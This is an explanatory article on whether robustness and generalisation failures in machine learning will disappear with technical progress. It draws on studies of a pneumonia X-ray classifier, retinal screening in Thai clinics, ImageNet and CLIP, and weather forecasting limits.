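# Whether robustness and generalisation failures in AI are purely technical problems that progress will remove

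## What robustness and generalisation failures are

Most AI systems in wide use today, including image classifiers and chatbots, are built with machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a system can do very well in its developers' tests and then do badly in use, because a clinic has poor lighting, a user phrases a question oddly, or someone tries to fool it. A generalisation failure occurs when a system fails to apply what it learned from old cases to new ones. A robustness failure occurs when its performance drops because conditions have changed. The two overlap, and much of the writing on the subject uses the terms interchangeably.

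Some people think robustness and generalisation failures are engineering problems that further progress will remove. Others think they show a limit of present methods, or of what technical work can settle at all. Judging either view requires knowing what a test score measures.

### What a test score measures

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to estimate from a chest X-ray the probability that the patient has pneumonia. They wanted to see how well it would work at hospitals other than those that supplied its training images. The network is in effect a very long formula, with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers called parameters, that turns the pixels of an image into a probability. During training, it receives an X-ray whose diagnosis is already on file and produces a probability.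 A loss function measures how far that probability is from the recorded answer. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to the next images. Nobody tells the network what pneumonia looks like, so it can learn to use anything in the image that helps reduce the loss.

A network with seven million parameters may have a low loss on its training images only because it has memorised many of them, so developers hold some data back. Zech and colleagues put 70% of the patients from their two main sources into a training set and 10% into a validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training. The remaining 20% formed a test set that played no part in training. They divided the data by patient so that no one's images would appear in more than one set.

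Developers use a test set to estimate a model's expected loss over the cases it will meet. Let P be the distribution of those cases, meaning their range and how often each occurs, let f be the trained model, and let L be the loss. The expected loss is R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)], where x is an image and y the correct answer. The average loss on the test set estimates this quantity, and the estimate improves as the test set grows, provided that the test cases are independent draws from P. If the cases in actual use come from a different distribution Q, the test score still estimates the loss over P, but it is not evidence about R_Q(f) without some further reason to think that P and Q are alike. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the field's vocabulary, that checking this assumption with statistical tests takes vast amounts of data and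 computation. In practice, developers mostly defend it by judgement, based on their knowledge of the subject.

In-distribution generalisation is doing well on new cases from P, which an ordinary test set measures. Out-of-distribution generalisation is doing well on cases from a different distribution. A system can generalise well in-distribution without generalising out-of-distribution at all. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that has to recognise cars but learns to recognise the highway behind them. Standard training does nothing to prevent this. As long as cars and highways go together in the data, they also go together in the test set, so the program gets an excellent score. Researchers call a feature like the highway a shortcut, and a later section discusses why systems pick up shortcuts so readily.

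### The pneumonia classifier in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

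| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had the most striking results. It scored 0.931 on new patients from the two hospital systems it was trained on, and 0.815 in Indiana. But when tested on each familiar hospital separately, it scored 0.733 and 0.805, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. It reached 0.931 only when the test images from both were pooled.

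Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% were positive, than in those from NIH, where 1.2% were. About nine in ten of all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A model that could tell the hospitals apart could therefore rank most pairs of positive and negative images correctly without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested this with a rule that scored each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and it achieved an AUC of 0.861.

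The researchers trained a separate network only to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field to mark left and right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided a sample of NIH images into 49 regions each, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also separate the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the inpatient wards without error. The researchers discovered afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

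A network can detect the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia model used that information. Better evidence comes from an experiment with five artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Pneumonia prevalence was 5% overall in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the model scored on new patients from the same two systems and the lower it scored in Indiana. With prevalence at 5% in both systems, it scored 0.739 on new patients from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

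The size of the effect is uncertain. Indiana supplied only 39 positive X-rays, so the figure of 0.815 has a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Three of the five comparisons between home and outside performance showed a clear drop. The study also dates from 2018, and its network worked on images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which destroys detail that a radiologist would want. Its scores don't show how well a current system would perform, but the mechanism is still of interest.

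### Four things to specify

So was the pneumonia classifier robust? The question has no answer as it stands, and the definition that Freiesleben and Grote propose makes clear why. On their account robustness is a relation with four parts. The target is whatever is supposed to stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes one has in mind, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target one will accept. The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, for every m in the domain D,

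d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

where T is the target, M the modifier, d a measure of distance and α the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) means that one sets the modifier to the value m, as in an experiment, instead of waiting to observe it there. The words "for every" make this a demanding standard. A single bad case inside the domain breaks robustness, however rarely it would occur.

For the classifier, the target could be the AUC and the modifier the hospital system that supplies the X-rays. The domain in the study contains one unfamiliar system, Indiana, but a company that wanted to sell the product nationally would need a far larger domain. The user sets the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote would set it lower for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. If a buyer will accept a loss of 0.05, the model trained on both sources fails, because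 its AUC falls by 0.116 between its pooled test and Indiana. The same model passes if the buyer will accept a loss of 0.12.

The choice of target matters just as much. Zech and colleagues also set the alarm threshold for each test set so that the model would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might require. On the pooled test set, the model correctly cleared 70.6% of the patients without pneumonia. In Indiana it cleared only 23.0%, and barely one in a hundred of the patients it flagged had the disease. These results seem far less tolerable than the fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815.

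A model can be robust in this sense without performing well. The model from the evenly balanced cohort lost only 0.007 when tested in Indiana and passes the buyer's test easily, but it scored 0.732 there, against 0.815 for the model that failed. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the balanced model had much less training data and the intervals overlap, but an Indiana hospital choosing on these figures would have taken the less robust model. A program that guessed at random would satisfy the inequality perfectly. Freiesleben and Grote accept this point and hold that analysing robustness only makes sense once a model generalises adequately in-distribution.

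### Kinds of change

Moving to a different hospital involves several changes at once. Let P(X) be how often each sort of image occurs, P(Y) how often the disease occurs, and P(Y | X) the probability of a positive diagnosis given the image. Different scanners and tokens alter P(X), which statisticians call covariate shift if nothing else about the task changes. A change in P(Y), such as the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%, is label shift. The program that extracted diagnoses from Mount Sinai's written reports counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources followed. Similar images could therefore receive different labels, which alters P(Y | X). Zech and colleagues could not say how much each difference contributed.

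A shift can also occur within a single hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76 on the data set it was developed from. Its AUC was 0.67 on another set from the same institution that extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

These are natural shifts, meaning that nobody intends them. A well-known case involves a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used it at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system had an accuracy above 90% in the laboratory. MIT Technology Review reported, in *Google’s medical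 AI was super accurate in a lab*, that it rejected more than a fifth of the images in use. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. An earlier validation on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), had used 25,326 "gradable" images, so it could not show how often a clinic would produce ungradable ones.

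In a prospective trial at nine Thai primary care sites, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening*, measured the system's accuracy at 94.7% for disease that threatens sight, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked the images. The move into Thai clinics did little harm to diagnostic accuracy but a lot of harm to the share of patients who left with an answer. Part of the remedy lay outside the software. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

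Some perturbations are deliberate. Freiesleben and Grote describe an attack in which someone adds imperceptible noise to pictures of moles, causing a classifier to report malignant tumours with high confidence. Here the modifier is the pixel values, and the domain is every alteration too small for a person to see. An attacker searches that domain for the worst alteration, whereas bad lighting isn't chosen to cause errors. A later section explains how such searches work and how far defences can protect against them.

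Sometimes using a system changes the data it receives. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that lets a COVID-19 model inform its triage decisions. High-risk patients, or people who distrust algorithms, may start going elsewhere. The model is then used on a population unlike the one in its training data, even though the scanners are the same and nobody has attacked the system. If the hospital retrains the model on the new patients, people may react to the new model too.

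A system's success against one of these changes is weak evidence that it will withstand the others. The retinal system kept its accuracy in Thai clinics, and *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that it detected 97.0% of severe cases in a clinical setting there, but neither study tested it against invisible noise. A system can also withstand one instance of a change and fail on another of the same kind. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on NIH images lost 0.025 in Indiana, which could easily be chance, and 0.055 at Mount Sinai, which is unlikely to be. With a tolerance of 0.03, the model is robust to the move to Indiana but not to the move to Mount Sinai. A claim that an AI system is robust, or a forecast that AI systems will become robust, therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the change and the tolerance.

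A system's performance may depend on a condition that no tester thought to vary, such as who types the questions. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but that when volunteers put the questions to them, the results were worse than those of a Google search.

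## What the claim that they will dissolve says

Written out as an argument, the optimistic view of these failures has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Every robustness or generalisation failure has a cause in the way engineers built or trained the system.
2. Engineers could build a system without those causes, or at least one that fails too rarely to matter.
3. Present methods, with more data, computation and refinement, are enough to build it.
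4. Developers will keep supplying data, computation and refinement for reasons of their own, and the failures will fade as a by-product.
5. None of this requires a decision about values, goals or institutions.

Therefore these failures are purely technical problems, and progress will remove them.

The premise about causes is the least disputed, although the Thai eye clinics cast some doubt on it, since the bad light and the queue of patients were not part of the software. Of the other four, the possibility claim is that a system could be built that is, for practical purposes, free of these failures. The method claim is that present methods, with more data, computation and refinement, are enough to produce such a system. The forecast is that the failures will fade as general progress continues, without special effort aimed at them. The purity claim is that only technical work is needed.

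The method claim and the forecast both imply the possibility claim, since nobody can build an impossible system. The forecast could be true even if the method claim is false, because ordinary progress may include replacing today's methods with better ones. The purity claim could be true even if nobody ever solves the problem.

### How the claims come apart

The possibility claim can be true even if the method claim is false. In his column *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes a network that is trained on X-rays from a top hospital and then used at an older hospital with older machines. It will probably miss conditions it used to spot, whereas "any human radiologist could walk over to this older hospital and still diagnose well." If Ng is right about radiologists, people can already cope with the change of hospital. It doesn't follow that training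 a network on more X-rays would ever enable it to do the same. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws a similar contrast between people and current models.

Another of Ng's cases shows how the method claim can hold while the forecast fails. A speech recogniser trained mainly on adult voices performed worse as its users became younger. Suppose its developers could fix this by recording a few thousand children and retraining the system. Present methods would then be enough. But if they instead bought ten times as many recordings of adults, because those were cheaper, the system might improve every year without getting much better at understanding children.

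Suppose the forecast comes true, and general-purpose models learn to read chest X-rays equally well from any scanner without anyone working on the problem. A screening programme would still have to choose an alarm threshold, and a programme with few radiologists might accept more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms. Whether a given error rate counts as a failure depends on that choice. So the claim that these failures are purely technical can be false even if the forecast is true.

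### Who holds which claim

The most natural support for the method claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In all these cases, Sutton finds that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the earlier approach by using more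 computation.

This compares methods but doesn't show how good the best one will become. A general method can outperform every alternative and still fail too often for use in a clinic. Chess and Go also have fixed rules, so a program competes under the same rules it practised with. Sutton never mentions robustness, and "search and learning" covers far more than today's language models.

Sutton's later remarks suggest that he wouldn't accept the method claim for those models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled part of a 2025 interview with him "Current architectures generalize poorly out of distribution", though the wording may be Patel's own. In the summary of a later conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts large language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns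 new ones, "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm that he and Javed favour. He therefore makes a version of the possibility claim about one related failure, though he has little faith in the dominant method.

Ng is optimistic in a different way, without forecasting that the failures will dissolve. He thinks the field is "getting better at addressing robustness", and he lists efforts aimed specifically at the failures: people vary the training data artificially, monitor systems after release, set alarms, and have begun to specify the conditions in which an algorithm is safe to use. He also complains that academics do far less work on robustness than its practical importance warrants, and he calls for more systematic solutions.

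Some writing about language models expresses a belief closer to the forecast. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, examine five common claims about these models, including that they are robust. They report that people now see robustness as a "much less prominent" issue than it was with hand-written systems, and that researchers often present language models as robust outside their training distribution without explicit supervision. On this view, robustness is a by-product of general training. As an example, they quote Bommasani and colleagues, who in 2021 called pretraining, the initial training on a mass of unlabelled data, "an effective, general-purpose way to improve accuracy" on out-of-distribution tests, which is a much weaker claim than that pretraining removes the failures.

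Rogers and Luccioni think that deep-learning systems are still brittle. They cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who went further and said in an interview that there are no fixes. His complaint concerns deep learning, so it contradicts the method claim but leaves open whether another kind of system would do better. Neither Sutton nor Ng asserts the purity claim, so citing either of them for the whole optimistic argument would be wrong.

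### What "dissolve" could mean

Some failures do go away. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that the hand-written programs of their day were competent within a certain range and completely incompetent just outside it. Rogers and Luccioni accept that machine learning has overcome this, because an unfamiliar input no longer breaks the system completely.

More often, progress makes a failure rarer without removing it. If a system's error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand while its use grows from ten thousand cases a day to a million, it still makes a hundred errors a day. Those errors may also keep affecting the same people. Rogers and Luccioni warn that failures can do the most harm to those who differ most from the typical training case, and mention people who may be denied asylum because of machine translation errors.

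A new way of using a system can also bring a failure that no earlier test would have looked for. Language models of the late 2010s often relied on shortcuts in the data for a particular task. Their successors could do a new task from a written prompt with a few examples, and developers then found that small changes in the prompt's wording or layout could alter the answer. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2022 evaluation of 30 models in which every one was sensitive to such changes. Those models are now old, so the result doesn't show how sensitive current ones are.

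Lastly, people can limit the harm from a failure without fixing the failure itself. Ng describes a visual inspection system whose performance dropped when the factory's lighting changed. An alarm could have reduced the number of faulty products that got through, though it wouldn't have made the system more accurate. The specialists who reviewed ungradable retinal images in Thailand similarly limited the harm to patients.

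An engineer who calls a system robust may mean only that it is "sufficiently useful in practice", as Rogers and Luccioni put it. They accept that current language models may meet that standard where the conditions of use match the training data in every way that matters. In many applications they don't match, because topics, vocabulary and the correct answers to factual questions change. The possibility claim sets a higher standard, that errors either disappear or become so rare and harmless that nobody has a practical reason to care.

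### Kinds of limit

Whether progress can remove a persistent failure depends on the obstacle. A logical limit applies to every possible system. If two patients have identical X-rays and only one has pneumonia, no program that sees only the image can be right about both, because it must give the same answer to the same input. Impossibility theorems about learning, covered in a later section, establish limits of this kind.

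A limit in the data affects every system that learns from that data alone. If cars always appear on highways in the training photographs, nothing in them shows whether the developers want the program to recognise cars or highways. A million more photographs of the same sort wouldn't help, but a few hundred of cars in fields might.

A limit of computation arises when the data determine the answer but working it out takes too long. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) recounts that Abbe and Bjerknes proposed at the start of the twentieth century to forecast the weather by solving the equations of physics. Solving the full set became feasible only with the supercomputers of the 1970s. A limit of cost is less strict, because the machine exists and somebody has to pay for it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues studied how far ahead anyone could forecast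 in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), and could afford only one pair of runs with their most detailed global model, whose grid points lay 3 km apart.

The limits of one method are easy to mistake for limits on every method. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and one estimate put the necessary record at about 10³⁰ years. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these studies assumed analogue forecasting, which looks for a past day that closely resembles today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Today's AI models forecast well after training on about 40 years of data. They learn a smooth rule for how the weather changes from one step to the next, so they don't need a close match, and they can learn from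 similar events in other regions. Their data also leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. The estimate may have been sound for analogue forecasting, but it didn't apply to other methods using the same records.

### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather forecasts have improved for decades. Meteorologists usually count a forecast as useful while its predicted departures from normal pressure patterns have a correlation of at least 60% with the real ones. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues report, the best global model was useful for about ten days ahead, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Bauer and colleagues put the gain at about one day per decade. The improvement has continued since. In the physics-based system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one upgrade improved upper-air ensemble scores more than any other single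 upgrade since 2011, according to the Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Centre also began issuing forecasts from an AI system in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, that system's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based system for most variables, up to 15 days ahead.

Yet chaos appears to limit how far this can go. Suppose first that errors double at a fixed rate, every T days. An initial error ε then reaches a size E, at which the forecast is useless, after

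t = T log₂(E/ε)

days. Every tenfold cut in ε buys the same extra 3.3T days, so forecasters could reach any range they liked by measuring precisely enough. But Lorenz showed in 1969 that in some kinds of turbulent flow, small-scale errors double faster than large-scale ones and spread upwards. Each further cut then buys less time than the one before. If the first bought five days and each later one half as much as its predecessor (the halving is invented for illustration), an endless series of improvements would add 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days in total.

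Zhang and colleagues estimated the real limit of weather forecasting by running a global model ten times from each of six starting dates, with differences between the starting conditions only a tenth as large as the uncertainty in the best current measurements. After 15 days, each run from one winter date looked almost like a random draw from the weather typical of the season. One run had northern Europe slightly warmer than normal when a cold surge had struck. They concluded that a tenfold cut in the initial uncertainty would extend forecasts by up to five days, to a limit of about two weeks. This is an unusual limit of data because only exact knowledge of the atmosphere would remove it, and no instrument supplies that.

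The figure is disputed. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the experiments, which led to the *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). *Confronting the unpredictable* (Hosansky, 2019) reports an estimate of two to three weeks from Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The boldest challenge is *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), in which Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of an AI model called GraphCast until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The best of these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days on average. But the adjustment used the weather that the model was supposed to predict, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% in GraphCast but by 21% at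 most in a different AI model, so part of the gain came from offsetting GraphCast's faults. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also find that AI weather models generally lack the explosive growth of tiny errors that physics-based models show, which makes them doubtful evidence of how predictable the real atmosphere is.

Progress can be steady even when there is a real limit, and the record of progress may give little warning of that limit. If weather forecasts are useful for ten days and improve by one day per decade, they would take about forty years to reach the two-week limit. Error rates in AI systems could likewise be falling towards a floor. The comparison with weather cannot show that such a floor exists, because the argument for the weather limit depends on the physics of the atmosphere.

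Progress in weather forecasting also gives little support to the prediction about AI. Meteorologists worked deliberately on these errors, and one technique for estimating the current state of the atmosphere took more than ten years to develop and put into use. They could also check their predictions against the weather every day. Ng thinks that robustness in AI, by contrast, is hard to study systematically, and that performance on new data seems to involve "a huge component of luck".

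Average accuracy can hide failures in weather models too. ECMWF's AI system predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones substantially better than its physics-based one but tends to underestimate their intensity, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models. They also found that a change can improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another. The AI model Pangu-Weather has one version that forecasts in 24-hour steps and another that uses one-hour steps. Errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

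### Evidence for and against each claim

| Claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | A person, animal or machine that stays within a stated tolerance across a stated range of changes | A proof, on assumptions that hold in practice, that no system with the same information could do so |
| Method claim | Error rates on new kinds of change that keep falling towards the tolerance as developers add data and computation to present methods | A floor that more data and computation do not lower, especially if a different method gets below it with the same data |
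| Forecast | Failures that fade in systems whose developers made no special effort against them | Failures that fade only where developers target them, or new failures that replace old ones as fast as they go |
| Purity claim | Users with different goals who agree on what must stay stable and how much error is acceptable, or one system that satisfies them all | A failure that remains until somebody decides who should bear the errors, or that a change in an institution's rules cures when better software did not |

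## The argument from past progress

The forecast rests mainly on history. Its supporters can argue like this:

1. Researchers once thought that the methods of the day could not fix certain robustness failures, and those failures have since shrunk or gone.
2. Better data, larger scale and better training did most of the work.
3. The failures that remain resemble the earlier ones in whatever respect made those fixable.

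Therefore better data, scale and training will remove the remaining failures too.

The first two premises are about the past, so anyone can check them. Most of the disagreement is about the third. A doctor who has cured forty bacterial infections with an antibiotic has good reason to expect it to cure the next one, but no reason to expect it to cure a viral infection. To judge the argument, we need to know what fixed the earlier failures and whether the same methods would fix those that remain.

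### The record in image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and for about a decade it was the standard test of image classifiers. By 2018 the best classifier named the right class for 83% of the test photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers would score as well on new photographs. They collected 10,000 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took the photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the same instructions to the online workers who checked the labels.

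Every classifier did worse on the new set, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and from 96% to 90% when it was allowed five guesses per photograph. The second drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Chance can't explain this, since random variation in a set of 10,000 photographs amounts to about one point either way. Another suspect was overuse of the old test set. Developers had tuned their systems against the same photographs for years, so the systems might have become good at those photographs in particular. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and the scores followed a straight line:

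new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is above 1, so better classifiers' scores fell slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that they had unintentionally chosen slightly harder photographs. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the scores matched the originals almost exactly.

The line creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to measure robustness. A classifier with a higher ordinary score will usually do better on the new photographs too, even if it is no better at coping with change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed a measure called effective robustness. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary classifier whose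 standard accuracy is x. Then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

is the effective robustness of f. Suppose a classifier scores 75% on ImageNet. The line above predicts 63% on the new photographs. If the classifier reaches 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points. If it reaches only 63%, its effective robustness is zero, however good its ordinary score may be.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust. They concentrated on natural shifts, such as photographs from a different source or neighbouring frames of a video. Most of the robustness techniques gave no effective robustness on these shifts. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial noise did gain an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames. But they lost so much ordinary accuracy that one common type of network scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted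 frames than it did without the technique.

Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much. On new photographs like those of Recht and colleagues, the gains were about one or two points, even for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. One network trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing. Taori and colleagues noted that larger data sets brought diminishing returns, and expected that progress would "likely require new algorithmic ideas". People, by contrast, do about equally well on the old and new photographs.

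Less than a year later, OpenAI released CLIP, which did much better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet to match each picture with its accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the best match. A typical ImageNet classifier lost 12 points on the new photographs, while the CLIP models lost about 6. They also lost much less than earlier systems on sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles.

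This is the best case for the first premise. Experts who had studied the problem closely doubted that more data would do much, but a system built largely on more data then halved the loss. It also supports the forecast in particular, because a general-purpose model did better on these tests than years of work on robustness techniques, which had achieved almost nothing. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the work of 2021 as showing that "human-level distributional robustness is possible" with sufficient data. That overstates the result on the re-collected photographs, where people lose almost nothing and CLIP still lost 6 points.

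CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear which change explained its success. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of pictures, the kinds of pictures, the use of text in training, the use of text when classifying, and the loss function that rewards correct pairing.

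To test the effect of text, the researchers found the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both fell roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so text alone had added no robustness. They also ran the reverse experiment on another collection with more varied pictures, training a network on the pictures alone and using the captions only to search for class names. It performed about as well as a network trained in CLIP's way.

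Earlier work had already ruled out the number of pictures as the cause, because removing a random part of a training set makes a classifier less accurate but doesn't change its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues named the kinds of pictures as the main cause. Text had helped only indirectly, because developers who can use existing captions don't need to label pictures by hand, so they can gather a much wider range of them.

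The second premise therefore needs correcting. More data of the same sort made image classifiers more accurate but not more robust in this sense, while more varied data improved both accuracy and robustness.

### Coverage and transfer

If varied data explains CLIP's success, CLIP may do well on sketches because it trained on sketches. That would be coverage, where the training data include cases of the new type, rather than transfer, where a system copes with a type of case that its training data left out. In the notation used earlier, developers improve coverage by widening the training distribution P to include cases from Q, whereas better transfer lowers the expected loss over Q while P stays the same. Either will raise the test score, but only transfer gives much reason to expect success on the next change, for which nobody has collected data yet.

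The main objection to the argument from past progress is that the old failures went away because developers covered the cases where they occurred. If so, the third premise is true only of failures that developers can cover.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the training pictures that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own photographs are, then retrained CLIP. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, so near-copies of the test pictures can't explain CLIP's success.

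Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, sorted a large web collection by style and obtained about 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions, such as drawings. A CLIP model trained only on the natural pictures did clearly worse on renditions than one trained on a mixed set of the same size. This gap appeared at every scale they tried. When they replaced some of the natural pictures with renditions, accuracy on renditions improved greatly.

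These results are probably consistent. Removing the drawing that most resembles a test drawing still leaves many others in the training set, so CLIP could learn what drawings are like in general and apply that to a drawing of something else. When every drawing is removed, it has much less to learn from. So CLIP does transfer what it learns, but to images closer to its training data than its test scores suggest.

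Another way to separate coverage from transfer is to invent changes that no training set is likely to contain. An older benchmark, ImageNet-C, used blur, noise, simulated weather and compression faults. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web contains many blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle something new. They devised six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, one covers it with unrelated stickers, and one cuts it into bent vertical lines. They then tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs from 16 broad classes.

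The best models matched the best person on three of the distortions and clearly beat that person on the other three. People still did better on the most severe version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had far outperformed models on distorted images. The models had probably not been trained on these distortions, so broader training data is a poor explanation for the improvement, and Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected inputs.

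The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. A model can also match people and still perform poorly. One large model classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly but only 24.6% of those with stickers. After extra training on distorted photographs, its accuracy rose to 67.4% with stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information for these higher scores, but the model needed examples to learn how to use it. This is what one would expect if transfer accounted for part of the model's final accuracy and coverage for much of the rest.

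The models also made different mistakes from people. Models and people scored between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 means that they get exactly the same pictures wrong. So people checking a model's work can't rely on their own sense of which pictures are difficult.

### Language models and ARC-AGI

A language model's training data may include the test questions. Rogers and Luccioni cite a public index with 375 entries on such contamination, and a study in which OpenAI's GPT models scored higher on old benchmarks than on new ones. Test designers can respond by altering the questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns school arithmetic problems into templates, so that the names and numbers can change while the reasoning stays the same. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem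 included an irrelevant remark. These results are strong evidence that those models used shortcuts, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models are far better at mathematics, but they may be no less sensitive to changed numbers, because a system can solve hard problems and still fail on easy ones.

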